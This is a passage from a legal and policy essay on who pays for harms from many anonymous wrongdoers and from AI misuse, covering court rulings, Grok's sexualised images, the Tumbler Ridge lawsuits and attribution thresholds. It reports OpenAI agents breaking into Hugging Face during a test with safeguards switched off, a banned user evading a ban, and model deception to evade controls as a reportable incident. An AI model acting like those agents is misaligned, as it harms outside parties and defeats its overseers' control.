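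Hammes describes Iraqi insurgents who copied one another's bombings, and they would be on the companies' side of that line. The 300 sharers in the channel are closer to the racing drivers if they encouraged each other, but a court would have to read what they wrote to know whether they did.

### Market share

The Supreme Court of California still let Sindell's case go ahead. It started from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. Each hunter had to pay for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot was not his. The court could not apply that rule unchanged to the drug companies, because the company that had supplied Sindell's mother might not be among those she had sued. So it required her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a part of her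 loss equal to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother took.

Dividing liability by market share works because there were many victims. If 1,000 women each lose $1 million and a company sold 10% of the pills, it pays each woman $100,000, or $100 million in total. That is about what the 100 women who took its pills lost. The dissenting judge, Frank Richardson, objected that a company might well be paying a woman it had never harmed. That is true of each payment, but the total still roughly matches the harm the company caused.

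If the teacher lost her job because of a single fake image and nobody knows which of the 20 makers produced it, dividing the loss by each maker's output would charge 19 people for something they did not do. They are hardly innocent, since they made other images of her, but with only one victim, their payments would never average out over many cases to match the damage each of them caused. A court would also need something like sales records to measure each maker's output, and anonymous accounts seldom provide them.

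### One victim and thousands of offenders

American courts have faced a real case much like the teacher's. A woman known in the proceedings as Amy was eight and nine when her uncle abused her to produce images. She seemed to recover, but at 17 she learned that people were trading the images online. Doyle Paroline, one of thousands who had them, pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing between 150 and 300 illegal images, including two of Amy. She did not know who he was, but she asked the court to make him pay for all her losses from the trade in her images, which she put at close to $3.4 million in lost income and treatment.

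The trial court awarded nothing, because nobody could show that Amy would have lost less without Paroline. The appeals court held him liable for all her losses. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected both answers by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that people can share responsibility for a harm that none of them caused alone. He cited a textbook example in which three people lean on a car and roll it off a cliff, though any two would have been enough. But he refused to make Paroline pay the shares of thousands of strangers with whom he had not acted in concert, and from whom he had no clear legal way to recover the money. Kennedy told courts to order an amount that fits the offender's "relative role" in causing the loss. They should consider how many images he had, whether he passed them on, whether he helped to produce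 them, and roughly how many other offenders there were.

The four dissenters were divided. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three of them, thought that Congress had required proof of the loss caused by this particular crime, and that such proof was impossible. He noted that a strict share, based on an estimate of 71,000 offenders, would be $47, and that earlier awards to Amy had ranged from $50 to $530,000 with no principle behind them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the full amount. She argued that people act jointly, even without a prearranged plan, if each knows that others are doing the same and that together they cause a single harm. Under her approach, a rich offender could pay instalments of about $56,000 a year as Amy's losses arose, and payments from other offenders would reduce what he owed.

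Roberts was right that Kennedy's test gives judges little help in choosing a figure. In 2018 Congress kept the test but added a minimum. The amended U.S. Code requires anyone convicted of trading in or possessing such images to pay each victim at least $3,000, more than sixty times the strict share in Amy's case. In *United States v. Berry*, a judge used the minimum to reject a defendant's request to pay each victim $1,000. Offenders stop paying once a victim has recovered her total loss. She may instead take a single payment, originally $35,000, from a fund that convicted offenders pay into.

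Congress chose the figure of $3,000 so that awards would not be trivial, and did not calculate it from the share of harm each offender caused. Even at that rate, Amy would need awards against more than 1,100 convicted offenders to recover $3.4 million.

### Rules that need no shared plan

Dividing the loss according to each person's relative role could work for the teacher, though the 2018 law covers only images of child sexual abuse and she is an adult. A judge might order each sharer to pay $500 and each maker $10,000, leaving $60,500 for the organiser. If the police caught only the organiser, five makers and 44 sharers, the teacher would receive $132,500, about a quarter of her loss. A minimum of $3,000 per person would raise that to $242,500.

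She would do better if the organiser and makers were each liable for the whole, as Sotomayor proposed for Paroline, and the sharers paid limited amounts. Sotomayor's argument fits the makers well, because there are few of them and each could see what the others were doing, but it is much harsher on a person who forwarded one picture. Dividing liability this way requires proof of what each person did and knew or should have known, but not of a plan. An outsider with a million followers could also owe more than a channel member whose post nobody opened.

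Joining a channel should not be enough to make someone liable. If a court divided the loss among everyone in the channel and everyone who shared an image outside it, 1,500 people would owe about $333 each, and two-thirds of them would have done nothing to the teacher. Parfit defined the group that causes a harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. This definition excludes the silent members because the campaign did not depend on them.

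Conspiracy law carries the greater danger of guilt by association, although its requirement of an agreement is meant to prevent it. If prosecutors persuade a jury that joining the channel was an agreement, the *Pinkerton* rule could make a silent member guilty of the makers' crimes. Kutz's principle has the same problem if a court infers the intention to take part from a membership list. Better evidence would be what a person posted, which images they had already seen, and whether they carried on after learning what was happening to the victim.

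## When the makers and hosts of AI systems answer for what users do

If the police never find most of the people who attacked the teacher, her best option may be to sue the company whose AI tool made the images. Hammes thought al-Qaeda was hard to deter because it had no return address. An AI company has an address, money, and lawyers who have to appear in court. It can also block thousands of abusive users with one software change, while a judgment against one user stops only that user. Victims therefore tend to bring claims against the supplier when the users are many, anonymous or abroad.

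Copyright owners were suing suppliers over what users did long before current AI systems existed. In 2005 the Supreme Court heard a case against two companies, including Grokster, whose file-sharing software people used to copy music and films. Open Casebook's *Secondary Liability and TPMs* reprints the Court's remark that, when a widely shared product has too many wrongdoers to pursue, suing its distributor may be "the only practical alternative". This explains why victims want to sue suppliers, but it does not show that a supplier did anything wrong, since a telephone company would often be just as convenient to sue.

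### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose an extortionist abroad uses a hosted model to write malware that shuts down an American clinic's computers. The clinic could accuse the model's provider of aiding and abetting the attack, of negligence, or of selling a defective product.

To prove aiding and abetting, the clinic has to show that the extortionist committed a wrong, that the provider knew it was playing a part in wrongdoing, and that the provider knowingly gave substantial help. These elements come from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a case about a burglar who killed a doctor in Washington. His partner, Linda Hamilton, did not know about that burglary, but she had kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods for years, and the court held her liable for the death. Judges weigh knowledge and help together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other.

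A negligence claim can succeed even if the provider did not know about the extortionist. The clinic would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. The duty is usually the obstacle, because American courts seldom require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. They are more willing to find a duty if the defendant's own conduct created the danger.

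A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective. The clinic might argue that the model's design was defective because a safer one was feasible and would have prevented the attack. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product if a company puts it on the European market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so an injured patient could rely on it but a European clinic could not.

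### The Supreme Court's limits

In January 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American anti-terrorism law. The family alleged that the companies knew Islamic State was using their sites to recruit and raise money, that their software recommended the group's posts, and that they removed too few of those posts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

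The justices accepted that the companies knew they played some part in Islamic State's activities. But the family did not allege that anyone had used the sites to plan the attack or that the companies had given the group special treatment. The recommendation software matched the group's posts with interested users as it did everyone else's. The companies' alleged fault was mostly a failure to act, and the family could not point to any duty to cut off customers who used the sites for illicit ends. The justices also objected that the family's theory would make the companies liable for every Islamic State attack anywhere.

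After this ruling, an AI provider that offers the same model to everyone is not an accomplice merely because it knows that some of its customers are criminals. The clinic still has a better case than Alassaf's family, because the model wrote the malware that the extortionist used. Lawfare also observed that the Court described the platforms as passive without mentioning that they remove posts and ban users. That description fits AI companies even less well, since they train their models to answer some requests and refuse others. But those refusals can help either side, because they show both that the provider has some control over what users do and that it did not want the crimes to succeed.

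In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that seven American gun manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. Mexico argued aiding and abetting because a federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over other people's crimes, unless the maker itself knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns.

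Mexico said the gun makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Justice Elena Kagan replied that the makers sold only to independent distributors, and that Mexico had neither named the dealers nor given any reason to think the makers could. She treated the makers' failure to supervise dealers as an omission, like the platforms' failure to remove posts. Mexico also complained about designs that appealed to the cartels, including a pistol with a picture of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that law-abiding customers might like them too.

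She contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets every month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the authorities had warned it that it was supplying lawbreaking doctors.

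An AI company that sells access through independent resellers is in much the same position as the gun makers if it doesn't know which resellers serve criminals. A feature that criminals like will not make the company an accomplice if many other customers want it. But if the company offered a volume discount to a known fraud gang after a police warning, it would look more like Direct Sales. The ruling protects AI companies less than gun makers because the gun statute does not cover AI. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) points out, Mexico had to rely on aiding and abetting because that statute rules out a claim based on negligence alone.

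The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal copying to particular connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and said this ended 98% of the identified copying. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, while it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

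In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the theory behind that verdict. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copying only if it intended them to use the service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the copying or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the copying and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

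Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. Sotomayor thought a supplier could still be liable for aiding and abetting if it served a particular customer despite being nearly certain that he would break the law. She compared this to handing a gun to someone who is certain to shoot a person with it. Cox was not liable under her test because it knew only which connection someone had used, not who in the house, dormitory or coffee shop had done the copying. She complained that the majority's rule would let a provider safely serve a customer who announced that his previous provider had cut him off for piracy.

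*The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens, lists generative AI services among the businesses the ruling may affect. A general-purpose model has substantial lawful uses, so a provider that does not encourage copying should be safe from this type of claim. The ruling is not binding in other areas of law. There, Sotomayor's reasoning is more dangerous for AI companies than it was for Cox, because a company that hosts a model can read a request, see which account sent it, and refuse it without cutting the customer off. The company may still be wrong about who the customer is, as the thefts of access keys showed.

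*Cox* also left open a separate copyright claim against companies that profit directly from copying they have the power to stop. The appeals court had rejected that claim because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' copying. A company that charges per AI request, however, earns money from each one, including those that produce illegal copies.

### Images that Grok made

None of these rulings covers cases in which the company's own system produces the harmful material. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI developed Grok and also owned X.

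The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in the 11 days to 8 January 2026. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. A more conservative New York Times count, covering nine days, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

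The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The campaign group also did not examine what users had asked for or whether the original pictures were already sexualised, so its total may include images of adults who had consented and of people who do not exist. Even if most of the images were of these kinds, hundreds of thousands would remain.

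Regulators acted within weeks. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X on 26 January. Ofcom and the Commission were examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of its own service, as British and European law require. Neither had to show that X wanted any particular user to humiliate anyone. However, Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of the way the British law applied to chatbots.

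Users chose the victims and gave the instructions, but xAI, unlike the maker of a photocopier, could see each request and refuse it. By mid-January X had limited Grok's image tools to paying users and then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The speed of these changes suggests that the company could have made them before it released the feature. Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from claims over what other people post, is a doubtful defence because Grok made these images itself.

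For the same reason, victims may not need to rely on secondary liability. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued the company in January over fake images of her and argued that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. That claim concerns what xAI built, so she does not have to prove that the company knew about the users involved or meant to help them.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

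On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. The company has admitted that it banned her account and that she got round the ban by opening a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It did not tell the police before the attack, and said afterwards that the conversations had not met its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

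Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims against OpenAI, and British Columbia added its own on 21 September. The province wants money for costs such as a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It alleges, though no court has tested this, that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

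In September OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in Canada, where most of the witnesses and records are. On 7 December it asked the American courts to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), drawing on a TechCrunch report, says that the victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A judge had ordered the release of the conversations a few days earlier (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), so outsiders will be able to check how fair a picture those numbers give.

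The aiding-and-abetting claim faces the same difficulty as the one in *Taamneh*, because a company that bans a user and refuses many of her requests does not appear to want her to succeed. The families can at least point to a particular user and attack, whereas Alassaf's family could not connect the attack in their case to the platforms. The families would still have to show that ChatGPT substantially helped her and that OpenAI knew it was doing so.

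Their negligence claim is stronger, but it depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to act. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argued in court that this special duty of therapists does not apply to it.

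A good practical reason not to make AI companies report every alarming conversation to the police is that nearly all the reports could be false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 of them and one in every 10,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 10,090 reports, fewer than 1% of them about a real plan, and thousands of people would come under suspicion for writing fiction or describing their fears.

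That argument is weaker here, because OpenAI's staff had singled out this user. A narrower duty could cover only cases where trained reviewers conclude that someone may be planning to kill. But that would give companies a reason not to employ reviewers, so for the duty to work, lawmakers would also have to require companies to review.

The families would also have to prove that a warning would have prevented the deaths. The police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there but later returned them. OpenAI can argue that another report, eight months before the attack, would have changed nothing. The families can reply that a report about gun violence would have meant more to officers who already knew the household. The ban also shows how little a provider can achieve alone, since the banned user got around it by opening another account.

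### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test run by OpenAI. No customer had asked them to do anything. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

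OpenAI cannot argue that it only supplied a general-purpose tool that someone else abused, so *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* are of little use to it. It also cannot rely on the fact that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm or that the harm was unforeseeable.

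The main dispute is therefore likely to be whether OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Its staff had switched off some safeguards for the test and let testing continue after the security alert in June. These facts help California, because an engineer who tests a hacking system can be expected to ask what happens if it gets out. OpenAI can respond that it did not foresee an attack on an unconnected company, and that after an accident people often exaggerate how obvious the risk was. Its lack of malicious intent, which Hugging Face's chief executive accepted, would matter in a prosecution for deliberate hacking but does not rebut an accusation of carelessness.

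### Models their developers no longer control

A provider that hosts its own model can act against a user who abuses it, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, mostly cannot. If another company runs the published model for paying customers, that company has most of the control.

| | Developer hosts the model | User runs a downloaded model | Another company hosts a downloaded model |
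|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer can see requests and accounts | The developer sees neither | The host can see both, but the developer cannot |
| Control | The developer sets the safeguards and can update them | The user can remove the safeguards | The host decides which safeguards to use |
| Ability to stop the use | The developer can refuse requests and ban accounts, though users may return under other names | The developer cannot recall the copies | The host can refuse and ban, though users may move elsewhere |

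The Supreme Court's reasoning about aiding and abetting favours developers of open-weight models, who usually know less about their users than Cox did and have no accounts to close. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, noted that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

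However, if developers were less responsible whenever they knew less about how their models were used, a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. The company also can't prevent abuse after it publishes the model, because it can't recall the copies. These are the best arguments for holding developers liable after release. A company that expects to pay for some of the damage has a reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, and to keep it private if the tests go badly.

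The first argument against developer liability is that one person may have altered the model and another used it to commit a crime, and the developer could not have stopped either of them. Unlimited liability might also drive out careful developers while leaving anonymous and foreign ones unaffected. The public would also lose, since researchers and small companies rely on open-weight models. Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July intrusion.

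A sensible compromise would judge developers by what they knew, or should have found out, when they published the model. If someone used an open-weight model to attack a clinic, the clinic would have to show that the developer could have foreseen this sort of attack, including by someone who had removed the safeguards, and that publishing the model was unreasonable given the risk. The clinic would not have to show that the developer knew of the attacker, and the developer would not have to monitor users it cannot see.

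Causation would still be difficult to prove, because the attacker might have managed just as well with another model. Özcan and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones. A developer that publishes the most capable open-weight model adds more to what criminals can do than one that publishes a model similar to twenty others. But if every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others' models, none would ever be responsible, and Thompson rejected the same excuse for officials.

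The revised EU directive on product liability exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model is unlikely to be liable under it. A company that publishes one as part of its business may not qualify for the exemption. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer.

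### What developers must report

Lawmakers have also imposed reporting duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

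A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for the first report: two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same legal duty to report, though they may learn about an incident only from the news.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

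The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by a developer losing control of a model or by someone gaining unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined in the Act as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade controls can also qualify if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify on that last ground. Grok's images would almost certainly not qualify.

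Neither law would have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. California's was not yet in force, and a user's conversations about gun violence would not meet its definition today. The duty in the AI Act begins only after an incident. Article 18 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires a hosting service that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life to tell the authorities promptly, even if the crime has not yet happened. To apply that duty to a private conversation with a chatbot, a court would have to decide that the chatbot is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information at its users' request.

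## How the permitted response differs between war, crime and AI misuse

An AI provider that decides a user is dangerous can close the account within minutes without knowing the user's name. The police need to know whose home they want to search, and in most democracies a judge has to approve the search first. A government doesn't need a judge's approval to bomb a target abroad, but international law lets it use force only in response to something much more serious than a computer break-in.

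The table sets these responses beside countermeasures, which are steps short of force that one state takes against another.

| | Armed force in self-defence | Countermeasures | Criminal law | Provider's refusal or ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The state under attack, and states it asks for help | The injured state | Police, prosecutors and courts with jurisdiction | The company that runs the model |
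| Against whom | The attacking state; lawyers disagree about armed groups abroad | The state responsible for the wrong | People who committed the crime or helped with it | The account, whoever is using it |
| On what proof | No agreed standard | No agreed standard, but a state that is mistaken commits a wrong itself | Reasonable grounds for a search, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Whatever the company decides is enough |
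| With what review | The Security Council, and perhaps a court years later | Perhaps a court or arbitrators, afterwards | A judge before most searches, then a trial and appeal | Usually the company itself |

A provider can act fast because it is only deciding who may use its own service. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators work out who is behind an account "where the evidence allows", and the company bans the accounts involved and passes relevant findings to governments. From then on the stricter rules of criminal law apply, because a prosecutor has to prove both what was done with the account and who did it.

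### Self-defence and countermeasures

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The state must report its actions to the Security Council immediately, and its force must be necessary and proportionate. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force and held that supplying rebels with weapons was not one. Many governments accept that a cyber operation could qualify if its effects matched those of a bombing, but stealing a political party's donor list does not qualify.

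The Court has also asked for solid evidence of who attacked. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Fifteen years later, in 2003, the Court found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and held that self-defence did not justify the American attacks.

Some targets of military force never get a court ruling on whether the attack was justified. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that US officials linked to al-Qaeda and chemical weapons. The owner denied both links, and much of the evidence later looked weak. When he sued, American courts dismissed the case because they regarded the decision to strike as a political question. By contrast, Steven Hatfill, the scientist whom the FBI wrongly pursued over the anthrax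 letters, won a settlement.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an international obligation, but which an injured state may take to make another state stop violating international law. It must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the violation does. Suppose Russian intelligence officers disable hospital computers in a European country. The country could shut down the servers they used, even if doing so would otherwise violate Russia's rights. But if the culprits turn out to be a gang with no connection to the Russian government, the country has itself violated international law.

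The victim state could not take countermeasures against the gang itself, because countermeasures are a remedy between states. It could take them against the state where the gang operates, but only if that state had broken an obligation, such as the disputed duty to stop hackers on its territory. A state can plead necessity, which the International Law Commission also recognises, without finding the culprit. It may interfere with a server in an innocent country if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously damage the other country's essential interests. Few cases of AI misuse would meet those conditions.

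### Groups in states that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them

In September 2014 the United States told the Security Council that it could strike Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Iraq had asked for help against attacks from Syrian territory, and the Americans argued that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to prevent them. Britain, Turkey and Australia have made similar arguments. Mexico, Brazil and other states object.

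Supporters point out that Article 51 mentions an armed attack without saying that a state has to carry it out. On 12 September 2001 the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence when nobody had established that a state was behind the previous day's attacks. It also seems unreasonable to require a country under attack from across a border to wait for a neighbour that will never act.

Opponents reply that the bombs fall on the territory of a state that may have attacked nobody. The International Court of Justice seemed to agree in 2004, when it described Article 51 as concerning an attack by one state on another, but a year later it left open whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could justify self-defence. The attacked state also decides for itself whether its neighbour is unwilling or unable to stop the attackers, and only militarily strong states can act on that decision.

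The supporters have the better reading of the Charter's words, but the opponents are right that the test is far too easy to abuse. Extending it to AI misuse would be especially dangerous, because any country where people can download an open-weight model is, in a sense, unable to stop them from misusing it. The armed-attack requirement prevents this, since a state may not bomb a country for hosting a gang of extortionists, even if the local police do little about them.

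### How certain is certain enough

A simple calculation shows why a ban needs much less evidence than an air strike. Let p be the probability that the target is responsible, W the cost of acting against an innocent target, and M the cost of sparing a guilty one. Acting is a mistake only if the target is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Holding back is a mistake only if the target is guilty, so its expected cost is pM. It is better to act when:

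pM > (1 − p)W, which means p > W/(W + M)

Suppose a provider thinks that leaving an extortionist's account open does nine times as much harm as banning an innocent customer. Then W = 1, M = 9, and the provider should ban the account if the chance of guilt is above 10%. Suppose a government thinks that bombing an innocent country is 99 times as harmful as failing to strike a guilty one. Then W = 99, M = 1, and the government should strike only if the chance of guilt is above 99%.

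The familiar legal standards fall between these. A civil court that regards a wrong finding for either side as equally bad should find for whichever side is more likely to be right, a threshold of 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part One*, warned that AI makes operations easier to deny, and so harder to attribute with the confidence that military, legal and political responses require. Lower confidence matters most for the most severe responses. If AI reduces an investigator's confidence from 99.5% to 90%, a government can no longer justify a military strike, but a provider can still ban the account.

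The probability must also be about the party that the response would target. An investigator may be 95% sure which group carried out an attack and 80% sure that, if it was that group, a state was directing it. She is then only 76% sure that the state was responsible. Being 95% sure is ample grounds for banning the group's accounts, but 76% is far too low for her government to strike the state.

All these costs are invented, and the formula leaves out some things that matter more than its numbers.

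The formula takes no account of rights. If a provider has 1,000 accounts that each have an 11% chance of belonging to an extortionist, then under the formula it should ban them all. On average, the bans prevent 990 units of harm by stopping 110 extortionists, and do 890 units of harm to the 890 innocent customers who lose their accounts. Each innocent customer can fairly complain that the evidence against her was poor. A prompt appeal may be a good enough answer if she has lost only an account, but it would be no answer if the state had imprisoned or killed her. Most people think that no government may do either on an 11% chance of guilt, even if doing so would prevent more harm than it caused.

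The formula also assumes that the response prevents the harm. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around her ban by opening a second account. If bans prevent only a third of the harm, the benefit of banning a guilty user falls from 9 to 3, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

Escalation is a more serious omission, because even a strike on the right country may provoke retaliation. If retaliation does harm R whether or not the target is guilty, the threshold becomes (W + R)/(W + M). Once R is as large as M, the threshold reaches 100%, so no amount of evidence makes the strike worthwhile, whereas under the original formula strong enough evidence always does.

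Finally, there are usually options between doing nothing and imposing the most severe response. A provider can limit an account while it investigates, and a government can expel diplomats or impose sanctions while it looks for better evidence. A soldier under fire often has no such option, which helps to explain why the law of war lets soldiers act with less certainty than a criminal court needs to convict, even though what they do is irreversible.

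### Deterring people with no address

Hammes thought that nobody could deter ideological groups. He did not expect even the danger of a contagious biological weapon to restrain them, because they believed a higher power would protect their members or reward them after death. If he was right, threatening to punish such people would achieve little. But attackers may also be deterred because an attack is likely to fail, or because it would achieve too little if it succeeded.

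Iyman Faris, an Ohio truck driver working for al-Qaeda, looked into cutting the suspension cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. Early in 2003 he sent his contacts the coded message that "the weather is too hot". According to American prosecutors, he had concluded that the bridge's security and structure made the plot unlikely to succeed. Al-Qaeda was no easier to locate and retaliate against than before, and its beliefs had not changed, but the prospect of failure deterred one of its members. Protecting one bridge did not stop the wider movement, though, and Faris might have looked for an easier target if the police had not caught him.

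People who want money are easier to discourage. Suppose each attempt at extortion costs a criminal $500 in stolen credentials and access to AI, and one victim in 50 pays $50,000. The criminal takes an average of $1,000 per attempt, a profit of $500. If more companies keep good backups and only one victim in 100 pays, the average takings fall to $500 and the profit disappears without anyone having to find the criminal.

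AI can reverse that result. If it cuts the cost of an attempt to $100, the same criminal makes $400 even when only one victim in 100 pays. Refusals and bans therefore help deter extortion if they keep the cost of an attempt high, but only while criminals have no equally good open-weight model to switch to.

Arrests and seizures have had some effect on gangs whose members are scattered across several countries. In February 2024 an international police operation led by Britain seized servers belonging to LockBit, a gang that rented its ransomware to affiliates. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims paid $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. The police operation does not account for the whole fall, since more victims were also refusing to pay. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running LockBit,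 but he was in Russia, where they could not arrest him.

Hammes's claim may therefore hold for members who are ready to die, but not for everyone the group depends on. A forger or a seller of stolen accounts may not want to be a martyr and may have a lot to lose from a prison sentence. The claim is weaker still for most AI misuse. A teenager who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate has a school, parents and usually an account in his own name.

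### When a state gives up its own protections

Lind and colleagues warned in 1989 that terrorists win "another sort of victory" if a state sets aside its legal protections to deal with them. An earlier example comes from Northern Ireland, where the authorities began detaining suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial in August 1971. Soldiers arrested 342 people on the first day, many on outdated intelligence, and the authorities released more than a hundred within two days. Violence rose sharply over the following months, and the policy is widely thought to have helped the IRA recruit.

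In terms of the formula, the authorities acted when p was low and also underestimated W. The harm from detaining an innocent man included the anger of his family and neighbours, some of whom had been willing to talk to the police. A trial would have forced the authorities to test their information before they relied on it.

The United States has gone further by treating the drug trade as a war. In September 2025 its forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that they said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. It published videos of many of the strikes but little evidence about who was on board. Critics replied that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the coast guard had for decades stopped such boats and sent their crews to trial.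 If the critics are right, nobody on board was a lawful target, and treating smuggling as war meant that US forces killed suspects without a trial to test the evidence against them.

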